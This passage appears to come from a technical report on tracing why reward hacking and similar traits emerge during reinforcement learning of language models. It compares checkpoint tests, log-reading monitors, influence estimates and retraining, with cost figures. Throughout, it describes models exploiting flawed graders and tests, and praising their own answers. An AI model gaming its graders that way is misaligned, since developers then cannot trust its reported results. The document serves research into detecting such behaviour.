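Beigi and colleagues did continue reinforcement learning, but they switched all tasks to a grader without the flaws, and hacking became rare. The model could still explain how to exploit the old tests, and when the flawed grader was restored, hacking returned much faster than it had first developed. A developer can run the same check after a restart by briefly restoring the original grader at the end of the corrected runs. If hacking returns almost at once, the correction suppressed the behaviour but left the model's knowledge of the hack in place, and the rollouts that taught it probably came before the restart checkpoint.

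## What each approach costs and how they can be combined

Restarting training is the most direct test of a cause, but it takes by far the most compute. Three sets of five runs from step 500 to step 1,000 amount to 7.5 complete training runs, and three sets of twenty amount to 30. A developer therefore wants to identify a likely cause before restarting training, and the other approaches can often do this with much less compute.

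| | What to store | What to compute | Question it answers | Traits it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing checkpoints | Weights at regular intervals | New answers to test prompts, with a label for each | When did the trait become common? | Anything a test prompt can bring out |
| Reading logs | Every rollout and its scores | Labels and score comparisons | What was the model writing, and what earned reward? | Traits visible in the training answers |
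| Influence estimates | Rollouts, advantages and weights, ideally from every update | A gradient for each rollout, plus the effect of later updates | Which rollouts pushed the model towards the trait? | Traits whose causes may look nothing like them |
| Retraining | Weights, optimizer state, tasks and graders | Several runs of each version | Would the trait have spread without these rewards? | Traits with a specific suspect |

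### Storage

Checkpoints take up most of the space. Qwen3-4B, which both Wang and colleagues and Deng and colleagues trained, has four billion parameters. At two bytes per weight, its weights fill 8 GB, so the 41 checkpoints of the example run would fill 328 GB.

Saving enough to resume training takes more storage. Adam, a very common optimizer, keeps two running averages for every weight, and training software often stores these along with a more precise copy of the weights, each at four bytes per weight. Saving this optimizer state adds 48 GB per checkpoint and brings the total to about 2.3 TB. A sensible compromise is to save the weights every 25 steps but the optimizer state only every 250, which takes about 570 GB and still allows a restart from step 250 or step 500.

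The log is small by comparison. If a rollout averages 2,000 tokens, or about 8 KB of text, the run's 1,024,000 rollouts fill about 8 GB, the same as one set of weights. Deleting them would save almost nothing. (All these figures are estimates from the size of the model and the text. A model a hundred times larger would need a hundred times the checkpoint storage, but no more space for its log.)

### Generating answers and reading logs

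SimHack's 325 training runs took about 9,000 hours on A100 graphics processors, or about 28 hours a run. They produced 19.3 million rollouts, so each rollout took roughly 1.7 seconds, including training. At that rate, the example run would take about 480 A100-hours, and the nine-test checkpoint search, with its 3,600 answers, would take less than two. These estimates are rough because the SimHack runs include both a 4-billion-parameter model and a much smaller one, and because longer answers take more time.

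Some tests take far more compute than generating an answer. The belief test on o3 needed 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint in its main experiment, so a search that tested nine checkpoints would need 324 copies.

For reading logs, Wang and colleagues measured the cost of their detectors on four runs:

| Detector | Tokens per run | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed monitor | 0.10 million | $0.003 |
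| Detection agent with Qwen3.5-plus | 1.67 million | $0.05 |
| Claude Code with Qwen3.5-plus | 2.04 million | $0.06 |
| Claude Code with Haiku | 2.35 million | $0.46 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet | 2.32 million | $1.54 |
| Claude Code with Opus | 1.28 million | $1.56 |

Most of the difference in cost comes from the price of the underlying model. Claude Code with Opus used fewer tokens than the detection agent but cost 34 times as much. Even so, its $1.56 is very little compared with the cost of training. The paper's training experiments took about 2,000 hours on H100 processors, or around 140 hours for each of the 14 runs it describes.

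The detection agent used more tokens on the HealthBench self-praise run, where the onset was sharp (2.38 million), than on the format run, where prevalence climbed slowly (1.83 million).

These agents read only part of the log. At the detection agent's average price per token, a language model could read all 25,600 rollouts in the example window for about $1.40, and the whole log for about $57. The true cost could be several times higher, because agents often reread the same text and providers may charge less for rereading, which would lower the average price. But if a cheap model can recognise the trait, the developer may as well use it to label the entire log. Narrowing the search to a window matters much more when people do the reading, or when the method computes a gradient for each rollout.

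### Reruns and simulated reruns

At 480 A100-hours per full run, the restart test would take about 3,600 A100-hours with five runs per version. With twenty, it would take about 14,300, more than the whole SimHack dataset took.

Generating fewer rollouts per prompt would use less compute but could change the result. Deng and colleagues found that more rollouts per prompt can make hacking start earlier, and suggest that the extra attempts make the model more likely to discover a rare hack. A restart with fewer rollouts per prompt might therefore delay hacking even if the suspected tasks did not contribute to it.

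SimHack could help choose which restart to run, since simulating a run takes far less compute than training one. However, it needs a label for every rollout in the real runs it learns from, and it covers only prompts from the same pool. Deng and colleagues tested it on changes such as prompt order and learning rate but not on corrections to a grader, so its use for choosing a restart is untested.

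### Why influence estimates cost more

Ordinary training needs only the combined gradient of a batch, but estimating influence requires a separate gradient for each rollout. For a four-billion-parameter model, each gradient takes up 8 GB, so saving one for every rollout in the example run would take about 8 million GB. Hu and colleagues avoid this with a "ghost dot product", which calculates the inner product of two gradients from intermediate results without constructing either gradient in full.

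A rollout's gradient also depends on the model's weights at the time of the update, and some algorithms update the model many times on one batch. In the toxicity experiment of Liu and colleagues, each batch of 64 continuations produced 32 updates, so TracIn would need 32 sets of intermediate weights per batch. Hu and colleagues use only the weights from the start of each round, which avoids an extra pass through training.

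A developer who saved a checkpoint only every 25 steps could use the weights from step 650 for the whole window, which adds an error of unknown size. They could instead replay the window's updates from the logged rollouts, which requires the optimizer state from step 650 but doesn't require generating new answers.

RL-IF also requires the curvature of the loss, a table with one entry for every pair of weights. For four billion weights, that is 16 billion billion entries, but the method only has to multiply the table by the shift it is tracking. The result, called a Hessian-vector product, is the change in the gradient when the weights move slightly in the direction of that shift. A program can approximate it by computing the gradient before and after a small move, which takes about as much computation as two gradients.

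On six control tasks, Liu and colleagues found that scoring the samples and then retraining on the filtered data made a round take 62% to 128% longer than an ordinary one. Tracing a trait doesn't require the retraining, and the scoring alone added 36% to 83%, going by the paper's breakdown.

With GPT-Neo 2.7B, the full procedure took only about 1.5 times as long per step as ordinary training. But this experiment used a short horizon and short continuations, approximated the curvature, and trained only a small set of added weights, keeping the original model frozen. Liu and colleagues used a machine with four 46 GB graphics processors for their experiments, which suggests what hardware a small study needs but not what full training of a large model would require.

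Hu and colleagues report that their filter cut total training time on the same model to about a quarter. The saving came from training on less data, so a developer tracing a trait in a finished run wouldn't get it and would still have to compute the scores.

### Scoring only the window

One way to combine the approaches is to find the window first and then estimate influence only inside it. Scoring every rollout in the example run takes 1,024,000 gradients, but scoring only those from the 25 steps between 650 and 675 takes 25,600, a fortieth as many. Hu and colleagues scored a similar number in their toxicity experiment, about 27,900 continuations (109 rounds of 256), though these were much shorter than most programming answers.

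Scoring only the window leaves out everything before it, and the window contains only about 5 of the roughly 70 points that prevalence gains over the run. The wider bracket from step 500 to step 750 contains 34 of those points, but scoring all of it takes 256,000 gradients. A developer could instead score every tenth step in that bracket, which takes 25,600 gradients, the same number as the window, and covers much more of the rise. This would miss most individual rollouts but should be enough to compare sets of tasks.

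To explain the trait in the finished model, the developer must also extend the scores to step 1,000, because later training can cancel or amplify a rollout's effect. Scores that stop earlier can also be systematically biased. Liu and colleagues found that one-round scores tended to overrate samples from late in an episode.

Carrying the scores forward uses up much of the saving, because it involves every later batch. The calculation can at least run backwards, which is mathematically equivalent. The developer starts with the target's gradient at step 1,000 and carries that one list back to the window, instead of carrying a separate shift forward for each rollout. The table assumes one update per step, two gradients per rollout for each Hessian-vector product, and no correction for later sampling:

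| Rollouts scored | Model whose trait is measured | Gradients computed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole run | Step 1,000 | 3,072,000 |
| Window | Step 1,000 | 742,400 |
| Window, using 64 rollouts from each batch for the curvature | Step 1,000 | 70,400 |
| Window | Step 675 | 76,800 |

With the full calculation, scoring only the window takes about a quarter of the compute needed to score the whole run. Sampling the batches reduces this to about a fortieth but makes the curvature estimate noisier. Stopping at step 675 gives the same reduction, but the scores then explain only the rise inside the window, not the trait in the finished model.

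Accuracy is a bigger concern than cost, because the window is 325 steps from the end of the run and Liu and colleagues checked their scores over only a few rounds. Stopping at the end of the window therefore seems safer, with a restart to test whether the effect lasts.

Before computing any gradients, a developer who can write a corrected grader can run it on the logged answers and recalculate each advantage, which takes less compute than computing gradients. In a group with one successful hack, three legitimate passes and twelve failures, the hack has an advantage of 1.73 under the original grader and −0.48 under the corrected one, which fails it. Rollouts whose advantage changes sign were pushing the model in the wrong direction.

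Hu and colleagues have some evidence for this kind of shortcut. The records that their method scored as most harmful often had an advantage estimate with the wrong sign. Filtering by sign and size of error worked about as well as their full method on FrozenLake. On MiniGrid, a larger navigation task, it did worse than ordinary training, probably in part because they had too few repeated visits to estimate the true advantage. A reliable corrected grader would avoid that problem, though nobody appears to have tested the idea on reward hacking.

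The two-stage combination is also an inference from separate results. The detector tests compare ways of reading logs, and the RL-IF tests compare influence estimates, so neither shows which approach is better at finding a cause in the same run. Nautiyal's planted-word test offers only a limited comparison, because the text search beat the gradient rankings on a word that was easy to search for.

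Hu and colleagues come closest to combining the approaches, because they tracked the probability of a behaviour while scoring the records from each round. In Acrobot, where the model swings up a jointed arm, the scores became mostly noise once learning had nearly finished, as they had in the driving simulation. This supports scoring rollouts while a trait is rising, at least for a single action in a simple task.

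### Matching the approach to the trait

When a trait rises sharply, it makes sense to search the checkpoints for the rise and then read the training records from that window, because the rewards that drove it are concentrated in a short stretch. Comparing scores within groups may reveal the flaw without any gradients. If several sets of tasks remain plausible causes, influence estimates can help choose which one to correct in a restart. Wang and colleagues' results support only the first step, finding the date, and they come from logs.

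If the trait rose slowly, the developer should test a few widely spaced checkpoints and then compare scores across the whole log, because any single window would contain little of the rise. If the comparisons show no preference for the trait, the developer could use influence estimates to score 40 groups from each 25-step interval. This takes 25,600 gradients, the same as scoring one window, and can show whether one source of tasks pushed towards the trait throughout training. Influence estimates have not been tested for this use.

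If the trait may have been present before the run, the developer should test the starting checkpoint on more answers than the others. If 0.5% of its answers show the trait, a sample of 1,000 would miss it less than 1% of the time. If the trait is there, the developer can then search the earlier training data. Retraining without the suspected examples is the best-supported method, because it worked in *Countdown-Code*. Influence estimates are also better justified for a fixed collection of examples than for reinforcement learning. However, the same experiment showed that a clean starting checkpoint doesn't rule out an earlier source.

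A trait that appears only under certain prompts is easy to miss in an average. If the model shows it in 20% of its answers to 2% of the prompts, a mixed test with 400 answers would contain between one and two cases, while 400 answers to the right prompts would contain about 80. Testing checkpoints on those prompts is the best first step, because the training log may not include similar prompts.

There may then be no obvious place in the log to look for a cause. A developer could use an influence estimate, with a target built from the model's own answers to those prompts, to find tasks to examine. The evidence for this use is weak, so the developer should treat the highest-scoring tasks as candidates for a restart, not as an explanation.
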